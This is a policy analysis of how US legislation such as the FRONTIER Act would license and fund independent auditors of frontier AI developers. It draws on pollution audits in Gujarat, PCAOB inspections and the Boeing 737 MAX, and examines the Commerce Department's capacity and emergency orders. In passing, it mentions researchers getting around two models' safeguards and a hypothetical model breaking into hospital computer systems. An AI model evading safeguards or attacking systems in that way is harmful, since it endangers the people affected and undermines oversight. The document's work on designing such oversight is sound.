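The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit in three seasons each year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

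In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different audit system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to it and left the rest under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter got about $700.

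The colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system and found widespread corruption. About 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, but the colleges' repeat readings showed that 59 percent did. Auditors tended to report numbers just below the limit, perhaps because a plant that barely passes attracts less attention than one with very low readings.

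Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report false compliance. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly on the plants that hadn't chosen them, so the new system probably didn't just attract better auditors.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the worst polluters cut back. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent where it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behavior mainly where plants expected a serious penalty.

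The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They tested the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They doubt that higher fees alone would have helped much, since auditors could have kept the extra money without improving their audits.

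An IVO would have the same reason to please its client as the Gujarat auditors, who misreported even though they could lose their certification. But AI audits differ from the Gujarat audits in three big ways. A second team can repeat a pollution reading in a day, whereas two honest IVOs may disagree about the chance of a catastrophe. A bonus for matching the second team could therefore teach IVOs to guess its answer, so rewarding them for finding planted faults would be safer. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, many more than the IVO market could support. And an IVO would need months to learn how a developer works, so yearly reassignment would waste much of its effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

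They also think auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that US experience shows this isn't enough without oversight. They cite even less encouraging evidence from two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

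### Inspections of financial auditors

Public companies in the United States also choose and pay their auditors. After several accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors' work. Its inspectors record a serious deficiency when an auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The table shows how often they found one in the audits they inspected at the four largest accounting firms, the "Big Four". The figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and, for 2025, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

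| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with a serious deficiency | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Other auditors do worse. Two somewhat smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 percent in 2025 (Flook, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, 2026). For audits of brokerage firms, the figure was 66 percent (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

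The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts are wrong. Inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rates probably overstate the problem. Still, these auditors are experienced, work to detailed standards, and know that inspectors may check their files. New IVOs with much vaguer standards will probably make at least as many mistakes.

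The drop to 8 percent could mean that the Big Four improved or that the inspectors became more lenient. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post considers leniency more likely. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 percent, and the post puts the odds that chance explains the fall from 2024 at 1 in 14,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB had dated all four firms' reports the same day a year earlier, but this time the dates spanned nine weeks, possibly because some firms persuaded it to remove findings. The post acknowledges that this is speculation, since the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret.

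The same doubt could arise about IVOs. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and an administration that wanted AI companies to succeed could press the office to be lenient with their auditors. If the Under Secretary reported that every IVO was doing well, the public would have trouble telling whether that was true. Commerce should keep its inspectors' original findings and a record of who changed them, and someone outside the department should be able to read both.

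### Boeing and delegated certification

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a regulator can lose track of what it has approved. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers check and approve designs on its behalf, partly because it doesn't have enough experts to do everything itself. Boeing paid its employees in this role, but they had a duty to the FAA.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down because of a reading from a single sensor. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and the FAA officials deciding how to train pilots didn't know about the change. Faulty readings set off MCAS before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the responding employees who did work for the FAA perceived undue pressure.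 In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

An IVO would be more independent than Boeing's employees because it would be a separate company, but that separation matters less if Corran is its only client. AI lacks aviation's decades of accident data and detailed engineering rules, so a developer can more easily argue that a worrying result is harmless.

The Boeing 737 MAX couldn't carry passengers until the FAA certified it. That safeguard failed because FAA officials had outdated information about the plane, and a regulator could likewise approve an AI model based on an audit done before the developer trained it further. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over who does certification work on its behalf and by penalizing supervisors who interfere with that work. An AI law should also penalize anyone at a developer or an independent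 verification organization (IVO) who pressures an assessor to change a finding.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on the auditor's incentives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Warns readers about fees and other ties | A strict auditor still loses the client |
| Rotation | Reduces the future fees at stake | Each new auditor starts out knowing little; Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports |
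| Random assignment | Stops a client from replacing a strict auditor | Hard to do with only two or three IVOs |
| Pooled fees | Stop a client from cutting a strict auditor's pay | Do little if the client still chooses the auditor |
| Public funding | Ends the auditor's dependence on developers' money | Makes it dependent on politicians' budgets |
| Auditor liability | Makes leniency more expensive | Heavy liability could drive good firms out |
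| Re-audits | Make it more likely that someone catches leniency | Need a second expert team with the same access |

The July text requires a good deal of disclosure, which is easy to provide. But everyone would already know that Corran pays Garrick, and Corran could still cite a lenient report in court or before Congress. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

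Re-audits would do more. If the government repeated 20 percent of assessments, as in Gujarat, and a repeat exposed leniency 80 percent of the time, it would catch 16 percent of lenient reports, too few to deter Garrick. To reach 25 percent, it would have to repeat about 31 percent of assessments. If five developers each had two assessments a year, that would mean about three re-audits a year, which seems affordable. But if Garrick had only two clients, the government would have to repeat more than six of the ten. It would be easier to have someone other than Corran choose and pay Garrick, which would remove Garrick's reason to be lenient, and then do a few re-audits as a check.

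Liability could help if Congress capped it. The July text would shield IVOs from nearly all lawsuits. Full liability for a $200 billion catastrophe would add little, because Garrick would go bankrupt long before paying that much. A $20 million penalty for a negligent report is more realistic. Getting caught would then cost Garrick $60 million, including the value of its lost license, and the government would have to catch only about 17 percent of lenient reports to deter them.

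LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that was lenient with a dangerous company would lose its own money, which is an advantage over an IVO. But an insurer pays for losses only up to its policy limit. The earlier $50 million safeguard, which cuts the chance of an attack from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent, saves society $800 million in expected losses. It saves an insurer with a $1 billion policy only $4 million, so the insurer has little reason to insist on it.

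Insurers may not want this business. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers that exclude AI losses from their policies and lack the data to price them. It recommends licensed IVOs and a federal backstop for catastrophic losses. Insurance is probably better as a supplement to audits than as a substitute, and would work best for the smaller accidents that the July text doesn't cover.

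Public funding would avoid all of these bargains with developers. Stein (2024) compared nine auditing regimes and found that the best division of work between public and private auditors depends heavily on the industry and the conditions of the audit. At $5 million each, assessing five very large developers would cost $25 million a year. The government can afford that, though it's hard to see why taxpayers should pay to audit companies that each spend billions on AI.

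Donations are another option, but donors have interests too. AVERI, the research institute that promotes frontier AI audits, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports. Its funders included Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. It also took donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not from executives. This funding does not show that AVERI is biased, but an IVO with similar funding might struggle to show that it was independent of the industry.

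### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these remedies. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would oversee AI audit firms, accredit them against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors. It also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so Congress needs a way for agencies to oversee private auditors effectively.

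The clearinghouse would solve most of Garrick's problem. Corran would pay the clearinghouse, which would pay Garrick and choose its next assignment, so a harsh report on Corran would cost Garrick nothing in future fees. Even a small chance of losing its license would then give Garrick a good reason to be honest. Garrick's staff might still hope for jobs at Corran, so the clearinghouse would also need rules on when they could accept one.

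The opt-in fee is the weakest part. A developer with something to hide might never join. If five developers each paid $5 million a year, any one of them could also threaten to leave and cut the clearinghouse's budget by 20 percent. Corran would then have the same power over the clearinghouse that it now has over Garrick. The fee should be mandatory for every very large developer. The July text would already do this on a small scale by making large developers pay for running the registration system.

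Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests an independently run fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. It cites the AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute initially ran. Independent management would also make it harder for a developer to complain privately to the people who pay its auditor.

The proposal is also vulnerable to the political pressure it warns about. If officials chose the auditors, they could assign a strict one to a company they disliked and a lenient one to a company they favored. A public lottery among qualified IVOs with room for another client would prevent most of this. With only three IVOs, Corran could still get the one it wanted by objecting to the other two, so it should have to prove a specific conflict of interest for each objection. An assignment of about three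 years would give the IVO time to learn Corran's systems and use that knowledge.

Congress could add this to the July text without creating a second accreditor, because the Under Secretary would already license IVOs. Congress would mainly have to replace the provision that lets a developer hire its own IVO, and require the developer to pay into a common fund.

### The yearly GAO report

Under the July text, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report each year on the IVO market to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the reports would also recommend ways to preserve IVOs' independence from the AI industry. The GAO works for Congress, so the Secretary of Commerce couldn't replace its leaders or cut its budget. That makes it well suited to checking whether the Under Secretary has been too lenient with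 IVOs.

The GAO could not learn much about an IVO's strictness by counting its bad reports. An IVO with two clients might write only four reports a year. If it reported serious weaknesses in one of the four and a rival did so in three, the rival might be stricter or might have worse clients.

The GAO would learn more from the details of individual cases. It should compare each IVO's fees with the hours its staff worked, because a price too low to cover the work was a warning sign in Gujarat. It should look for developers that changed IVOs soon after a bad report, and for assessors who went to work for a company they had assessed. It should also compare drafts with final reports and ask who requested each change. The GAO would need unredacted records from Commerce and the IVOs, and Congress should guarantee that access in the bill.

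The GAO can't revoke a license or order a new assessment, and Congress often takes years to act on its recommendations. If the GAO found that developers were dropping strict IVOs, developers could keep doing so until Congress changed the law. The bill could shorten this delay by requiring the Under Secretary to start assigning IVOs whenever the GAO finds that developers' control over hiring has compromised the IVOs' independence.

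## The Commerce Department's tasks and capacity

Most of these remedies depend on an Under Secretary's office that the Commerce Department doesn't have yet. If that office had too few staff, or a head who wanted it to do little, much of the July text of the FRONTIER Act would have no effect.

### Why the bills choose Commerce

The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and the November update of the FRONTIER Act would each put a new regulator in Commerce, Hashim and colleagues report. Two of the department's agencies already do related work. NIST, its standards agency, specializes in measurement and houses CAISI, the AI testing office. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of sensitive technology. In November 2026 Commerce issued a rule to close a loophole in its limits on AI chip exports (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*).

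*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the department also required Anthropic to get export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. That account needs confirmation, but if it is right, Commerce has already restricted the movement of a frontier model's weights.

The bureau's experience with export rules would help less than it seems. The chip rule was an "interim final rule", which an agency issues without first collecting public comments, and export control law exempts the bureau from most of the usual rulemaking procedure. The July text would make the Under Secretary follow the usual procedure, so the new office would work much more slowly.

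Congress's committee structure is probably another reason the bill gives the work to the Commerce Department. Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the FRONTIER Act went to that committee and to the Science Committee, which oversees NIST. A bill that gave the work to an intelligence agency would also have to get through other committees.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

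The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models and write guidance on their risks. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mandate. CAISI was to test models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, examine foreign AI systems, write voluntary standards, and serve as the industry's main contact in the government. It was also to oppose foreign regulations that it considered a needless burden on American technology.

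No statute established CAISI, so a later Secretary could rename it again or close it. On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026.

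Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" for everything CAISI would have to do. He proposed amendments to provide $100 million a year and to remove a cap on how many top technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew both because he did not yet know the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but feared that a fight over it would hold up the bill. The bill stalled anyway, and by 17 September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

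CAISI's budget can support only a small staff. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overhead, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. CAISI also lost two prominent officials, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, around the time of the July text.

### Three designs for the office

The Romney bill of 2024, which Congress never voted on, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in Commerce, led by an under secretary with national security experience. A developer would have tested its model with an evaluation the office designed and submitted the results. The office could have taken up to 90 days to review them and could have prohibited the release if serious risks remained.

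The bill covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but not loss of control. It would also have required owners of large data centers to report their locations, and sellers of advanced chips to check the identity of foreign customers. The AI Safety Institute would have stayed outside the review office and given technical help to both the office and the developers.

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have given the main job to CAISI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists voluntary standards among CAISI's tasks, on subjects such as tampering with models and making them harder to trick. CAISI would also have licensed the IVOs. The July text gave the licensing to the new Under Secretary instead and did not mention CAISI.

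| | Romney bill, 2024 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the office | An under secretary | CAISI's director | An under secretary |
| Who appoints the head | The President, with Senate confirmation | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Money authorized | $50 million | $100 million a year for three years | None |
| Special hiring powers | Up to 50 staff outside the usual civil service rules | Higher pay for technical experts | None |
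| Who assesses the developers | The developers, then the office | Licensed IVOs | Licensed IVOs |

One good reason to keep CAISI out of the licensing is that companies show NIST their problems partly because NIST can't punish them. If the same office also decided which auditors could stay in business and whether a framework met the legal minimum, companies would probably tell it less. The Romney bill handled this best by putting a regulator and a separate technical adviser in the same department.

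The July text also separates the two, apparently by omission. It doesn't require CAISI to help the Under Secretary or specify which office would test a model if both wanted to. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the CAISI bill, Commerce would have two AI offices competing for the same few experts. A short provision making CAISI the Under Secretary's technical adviser would prevent most of these problems.

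### The Under Secretary's standing tasks

The sponsors describe the Under Secretary's power to make rules as "narrow" in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The list of duties in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives is long all the same:

| Task | Timing |
|---|---|
| Set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks | Within 180 days of enactment, with a review every year |
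| Write the rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs | Within 180 days |
| Define which changes to a model or framework are significant | Within 180 days |
| Open confidential channels for incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Within 180 days |
| Review every report that a developer sends through those channels | Continuous |
| Run the registry of large developers and publish a list of them | From one year after enactment |
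| License IVOs, receive their reports and order extra assessments | Continuous |
| Settle disputes about redactions in IVO reports | Within 30 days of a request |
| Review the coverage thresholds | At least every two years |
| Report to Congress and the President on incidents | Every year, starting by January 2028 |

The Under Secretary would also advise the Secretary on emergency orders.

Members of the public could report incidents too, but the Under Secretary could choose which of their reports to review. That seems sensible, because users of a popular chatbot could submit thousands of mistaken reports. But an engineer who reports anonymously, as a member of the public, might therefore never get an answer.

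All three sets of rules and both reporting channels are due 180 days after the law takes effect. That period would start before an Under Secretary was in place. If the Secretary took two months to choose someone, and that person took another two to hire a few lawyers and engineers, the office would have about 60 days left to write the rules and set up the channels.

Large developers would have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment even if the minimum requirements weren't ready, so the first frameworks might reflect little except the companies' own preferences. A delay in licensing, however, would also delay the IVO requirement, because its one-year period starts only when the Under Secretary issues the first license. If the Under Secretary never issued one, no developer would ever have to hire an IVO.

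Congress could close this gap with a fallback. For example, if no IVO had a license 18 months after enactment, the law could require very large developers to accept an assessment by CAISI or by a provisional assessor that the GAO considered qualified.

### An office in one line

The July text creates the office through one line in its list of definitions, which names the position and has the Secretary of Commerce choose its holder. The bill doesn't set qualifications, a term of office or a salary, and it has no section on staff. Together with the duties elsewhere in the bill, the line is probably enough to create the position legally. Critics are right that the line is not much of a plan for running one of the most important technology regulators in the world.

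The bill's most obvious omission is funding. It authorizes no spending and lets the Under Secretary charge fees only to cover the cost of the registry. It also doesn't authorize the office to keep those fees, which federal agencies normally have to turn over to the Treasury.

The lack of an authorization would not stop Congress from funding the Under Secretary's office. An authorization only permits spending, and a separate appropriations law provides the money. Congress funded CAISI in 2026 although no statute had established it. But the office would have to request money every year, and a company that disliked it could lobby to cut its budget without having to change the law.

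A wider fee would be more secure. If the office cost $25 million a year and ten large developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2.5 million. That is less than 0.1 percent of Corran's yearly AI spending. The July text should let the Under Secretary collect this much and spend it without a yearly vote.

Pay may be harder to fix than the total budget. Ordinary federal pay scales stop below $200,000 a year, and a good frontier AI engineer can earn several times that at a developer. The Romney bill and the June draft included provisions to address this, but the July text does not. Higher federal salaries wouldn't match those at the companies, but they might be enough for people who want to do public service for a few years.

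### Appointment and political pressure

The President appoints the other under secretaries of Commerce, and the Senate confirms them. Under the Constitution, Congress can let a department head appoint "inferior officers", roughly those who work under a superior whom the Senate has confirmed. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the health secretary to appoint a panel of health experts because the secretary could remove its members and review their decisions.

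The Under Secretary for AI Security would probably pass the same test, for the same reason. But the lack of independence that makes the appointment lawful would also let the Secretary control the office. If the Under Secretary refused to license a weak IVO, the Secretary could find someone else to license it.

Senate confirmation would help somewhat. Senators could publicly question a nominee about ties to AI companies, how strict the IVO rules should be and when to expect the first license, and they could reject a nominee who had no relevant experience. Confirmation would do little once the person was in office, since the President can usually fire a confirmed under secretary at will. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a law that protected the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from being fired at will, so similar protection for an AI regulator might be struck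 down too.

Confirmation also takes time, often many months, and the July text gives the office only six months to write its rules. The best compromise is to require confirmation but let the Secretary immediately name an acting head, who could serve for no more than a year.

A hostile or timid Under Secretary could weaken the law without openly breaking it, by licensing no auditors, raising the coverage thresholds until few companies met them, or accepting every redaction. State attorneys general who opted in could make up for some of this by suing developers for penalties. But they would opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write but doesn't have to. If the office never wrote them, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in. To prevent this, the bill should let states opt in by sending a letter.

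Congress can protect the office's decisions better than it can protect the official who runs the office. It could require the Under Secretary to explain each license in writing, publish the technical staff's recommendation, and tell the relevant committees within a week if the decision goes against that recommendation. A Secretary could still overrule the staff, but it would be harder to do so quietly.

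These criticisms apply to the July text. The November update still places a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but it may differ from the July text on whether that regulator has a budget, special hiring powers or a Senate-confirmed head.

### How many people the work would take

Suppose ten large developers, including the five very large ones, each release or substantially modify six models a year, for a total of 60 releases. Suppose also that developers report 40 critical safety incidents a year, and that the office repeats three IVO assessments itself. The hours below are guesses, but they give an idea of the scale.

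| Work | Number a year | Staff weeks each | Total staff weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVO reports and developers' responses | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Yearly compliance audits | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Summaries of internal risks | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Incident reports | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Public reports on releases | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Repeated assessments | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| Total | | | 590 |

At 45 working weeks a year, this would occupy about 13 people. The office might need another 12 to write and revise the rules, eight to license and test IVOs, and seven for legal work, administration and security. It would need security staff because it would hold unredacted accounts of the weak points at every leading US developer. The total is 40 people, about as many as CAISI's entire 2026 budget could pay for.

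The estimate could easily be wrong by half in either direction. The number of incidents is especially uncertain, and a single investigation like the one at Hugging Face could occupy several people for months. But staffing even an office of 20 from CAISI would take half of CAISI's staff, who already have other work to do.

A release gate would require many more people if the government did the testing. If a team of six spent four weeks on each of the 60 releases, that would add:

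60 × 6 × 4 = 1,440 staff weeks

That is another 32 people, assuming releases are spread evenly over the year. But competitors often release models within days of each other. If ten models arrived in the same month, the office would need 60 testers at once, or some models would have to wait.

Computing could cost more than the staff. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used tokens worth $400,000. If each of the 60 tests used as much, computing would cost $24 million a year, more than the total amount in the House's CAISI bill. Developers could supply the computing for free, as they should for private auditors.

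The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about another proposal, in which a release gate would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An understaffed office would have to choose between approving models it had barely examined and delaying every launch. It would probably approve the models, because companies and the White House would complain about delays at once, while a careless approval might go unnoticed for years.

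This is a strong practical argument for the July text's reliance on IVOs, which moves most of the labor out of government and leaves a job that roughly 40 people could plausibly do. The system still needs a budget, because it depends most on the few people who check the IVOs.

### A regulator that also promotes the industry

Commerce exists largely to help American businesses grow and sell abroad. CAISI's 2025 mandate is both to test models and to defend US companies against foreign regulation. The Under Secretary would report to the same Secretary. An official who had just helped Corran win a contract overseas would not welcome a report that Corran's main product was unsafe.

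The department restricts companies, as the chip rule shows, but it also bargains with them. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license certain AI chip sales to China in exchange for 15 percent of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from those sales. If the government will relax a security restriction for money, it might also set aside a safety finding for money.

Congress has separated promotion from regulation before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until a 1974 law gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1996, after a fatal airline crash, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation. Two decades later, the FAA still failed to keep up with design changes to the Boeing 737 MAX, so an agency with no duty to promote an industry still needs enough experts with current information.

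A new independent agency would be the neatest solution, but it would take longer to set up, and the President might still control it. For now, Congress could keep the office in Commerce and limit the conflict by forbidding the Under Secretary to consider exports or a company's competitive position when licensing auditors or judging frameworks. It could also forbid trade officials to contact the office about a particular developer.

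### Energy and the intelligence agencies

The Department of Energy is better suited than Commerce to do some of the testing. Its national laboratories design nuclear weapons and employ thousands of scientists with security clearances. Testers can't judge whether a model's answer about a bomb is dangerous unless they know the right answer, which is classified. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would put its program for evaluating the whole range of advanced AI in the Department of Energy.

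The Energy Department's knowledge of nuclear physics doesn't help much in judging whether a safety team had enough time for its review, or whether an IVO is independent of its client. NIST already accredits private laboratories, so Commerce knows more about supervising auditors. Energy would also have a conflict of interest, because it works with AI companies to speed up its own research and would lose something if one of their models had to be withdrawn.

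The National Security Agency (NSA) probably knows more than any other part of the government about how a foreign state would steal model weights. But it also collects software flaws for its own spying, so it might want to use a model's dangerous hacking ability instead of having the developer remove it. Foreign customers would trust American models less if the NSA had the developers' unredacted records. Because the NSA works in secret, it is also badly suited to running a system that depends partly on public reports.

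Secrecy is already a problem. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) pointed out that the Trump administration had not published its framework for reviewing models, so it was unclear even which models the framework covered. An office in Commerce that had to publish draft rules and answer comments would be an improvement.

Other agencies can contribute without being in charge. Sen. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants NIST's experts to write binding safety standards in coordination with other agencies, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The Romney bill was more specific, requiring eight named agencies, including the Department of Energy and the NSA, to each lend the new office at least one employee for a year or more.

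The July text should borrow that idea, but with more specialists from each agency. A single specialist from Energy couldn't run a classified test alone, and the office would lose its nuclear expertise when that person's term ended. Four or five people from each of the most relevant agencies, with overlapping terms, would cost little and would let Commerce ask for a classified test without building its own laboratory.

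## How the government could approve, block or restrict a model

Suppose a classified test showed that Corran's new model could help someone design a weapon. Commerce's options would depend on whether the law required approval before release. If it did, Corran could not release the model until the government agreed, even if officials were slow or undecided. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would instead let Corran release the model unless the government ordered otherwise, so delay or indecision would leave it on the market.

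### Approval under the MONITOR Act

The MONITOR Act, which Sen. Schiff announced in December 2026, goes well beyond the monitoring he had called for that September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them. He thought Congress had failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves.

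As Hashim and colleagues describe the act, Corran would have to finish a model, have an IVO assess it and get approval from a new regulator in Commerce before launching it.

The wait for a decision would depend mostly on the regulator's deadline. The Romney bill of 2024 gave its review office up to 90 days. Suppose an approval law had the same limit, and Corran finished a model on 1 March 2029. If the IVO took four weeks and the regulator took all 90 days, Corran would get an answer on 27 June, nearly four months later.

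An approval law also has to specify what happens if officials miss the deadline. Under US merger law, companies that have notified the government of a deal can usually complete it after 30 days unless officials ask for more information or sue. Under drug law, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, even if the agency is late. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposal that resembles merger law. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block one, and a developer could launch if CAISI ran out of time. For a model that might cause a catastrophe, the drug rule is better, as long as the developer can ask a court to make the regulator decide.

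Unless the bill set its own rules for appeals, Corran could challenge a refusal much as it could challenge other federal decisions. A judge would ask whether the regulator had followed the law and had a reasonable basis for refusing, and would usually send a flawed decision back to the regulator instead of approving the model. The model would normally stay off the market in the meantime, so even a badly reasoned refusal could delay its release by months.

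Approval would also make a lenient IVO more valuable. Corran's revenue averages about $5.5 million a day. If a new model brought in half of that, launching two weeks earlier would be worth about $38 million, more than seven times the price of a $5 million audit. The case for having someone other than Corran choose the IVO is therefore even stronger than under the July text.

### Emergency orders in the July text

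The July text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model, its release or its internal use, but only after finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the text "a visibility bill at heart" and describes this power as "a big stick attached".

For a very large developer, the process could start with its IVO. The IVO would have 72 hours after identifying such a risk to refer it to the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The Secretary could also act without a referral, for instance after an incident report, including against a developer too small to need an IVO.

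Here is how a case might go if Garrick, Corran's IVO, found such a risk and the Secretary used the full time allowed:

| Date in 2029 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Garrick concludes that Corran's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 4 March | Garrick's time to refer the matter runs out |
| 6 March | The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination |
| 20 April | The provisional order expires after 45 days, and the Secretary issues a final order with a written finding |
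| 19 July | The final order expires after 90 days, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding and renews it |

The two orders would restrict the model for 135 days in all. Each would have to state its basis, what it restricted and the conditions for ending it. The Secretary would have to lift an order early if Corran met those conditions or the danger passed.

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would normally have to notify Corran and give it a chance to fix the problem. If Garrick had found a broken monitor, Corran might repair it in three days and avoid an order. The Secretary could skip this step if the risk was too immediate to wait, for example if the model was already breaking into hospital computer systems.

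Corran could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. In an approval system, by contrast, the developer normally has to show that its model is safe enough. After the hearing, Corran could challenge the order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the appeals court above it. Appeals often take longer than 135 days, so Corran's best hope in court would be to persuade a judge to pause the order while the case continued.

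The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak, as it often is for new models. If two experts disagreed about the chance of an attack and neither could prove the other wrong, a regulator with the power to approve models could refuse until Corran produced better evidence. With the same evidence, a Secretary who had to justify an emergency order might lose.

The referral process has a serious gap. Garrick would have to tell the Secretary about the risk, but the Secretary would only have to consider issuing an order. Congress would receive a copy of each order and a report twice a year on how the Secretary had used the power. It might learn little from these about a warning the Secretary ignored. The bill should require a written answer to every referral within a week, with a copy to the relevant committees.

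The July text would also make this power the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from a White House that wanted to use another law to restrict a model without the hearing and the time limits. But if the Secretary refused to act, no other department could restrict the model on those grounds. An agency might get around this rule by giving a different reason, such as export security.

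### What counts as imminent

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a large disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is not near, although most people would take an "imminent" catastrophe to be one that is about to happen. A model with a 0.5 percent yearly chance of causing an attack would qualify today if 0.5 percent is "material", a word the bill doesn't define.

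The literal reading would give the Secretary a much broader power than the label suggests. It would also require IVOs to refer any model with a material risk, perhaps including models they considered acceptable, and the Secretary might start to treat referrals as routine. A court might read the definition more narrowly because of the word "imminent", but Congress shouldn't rely on that.

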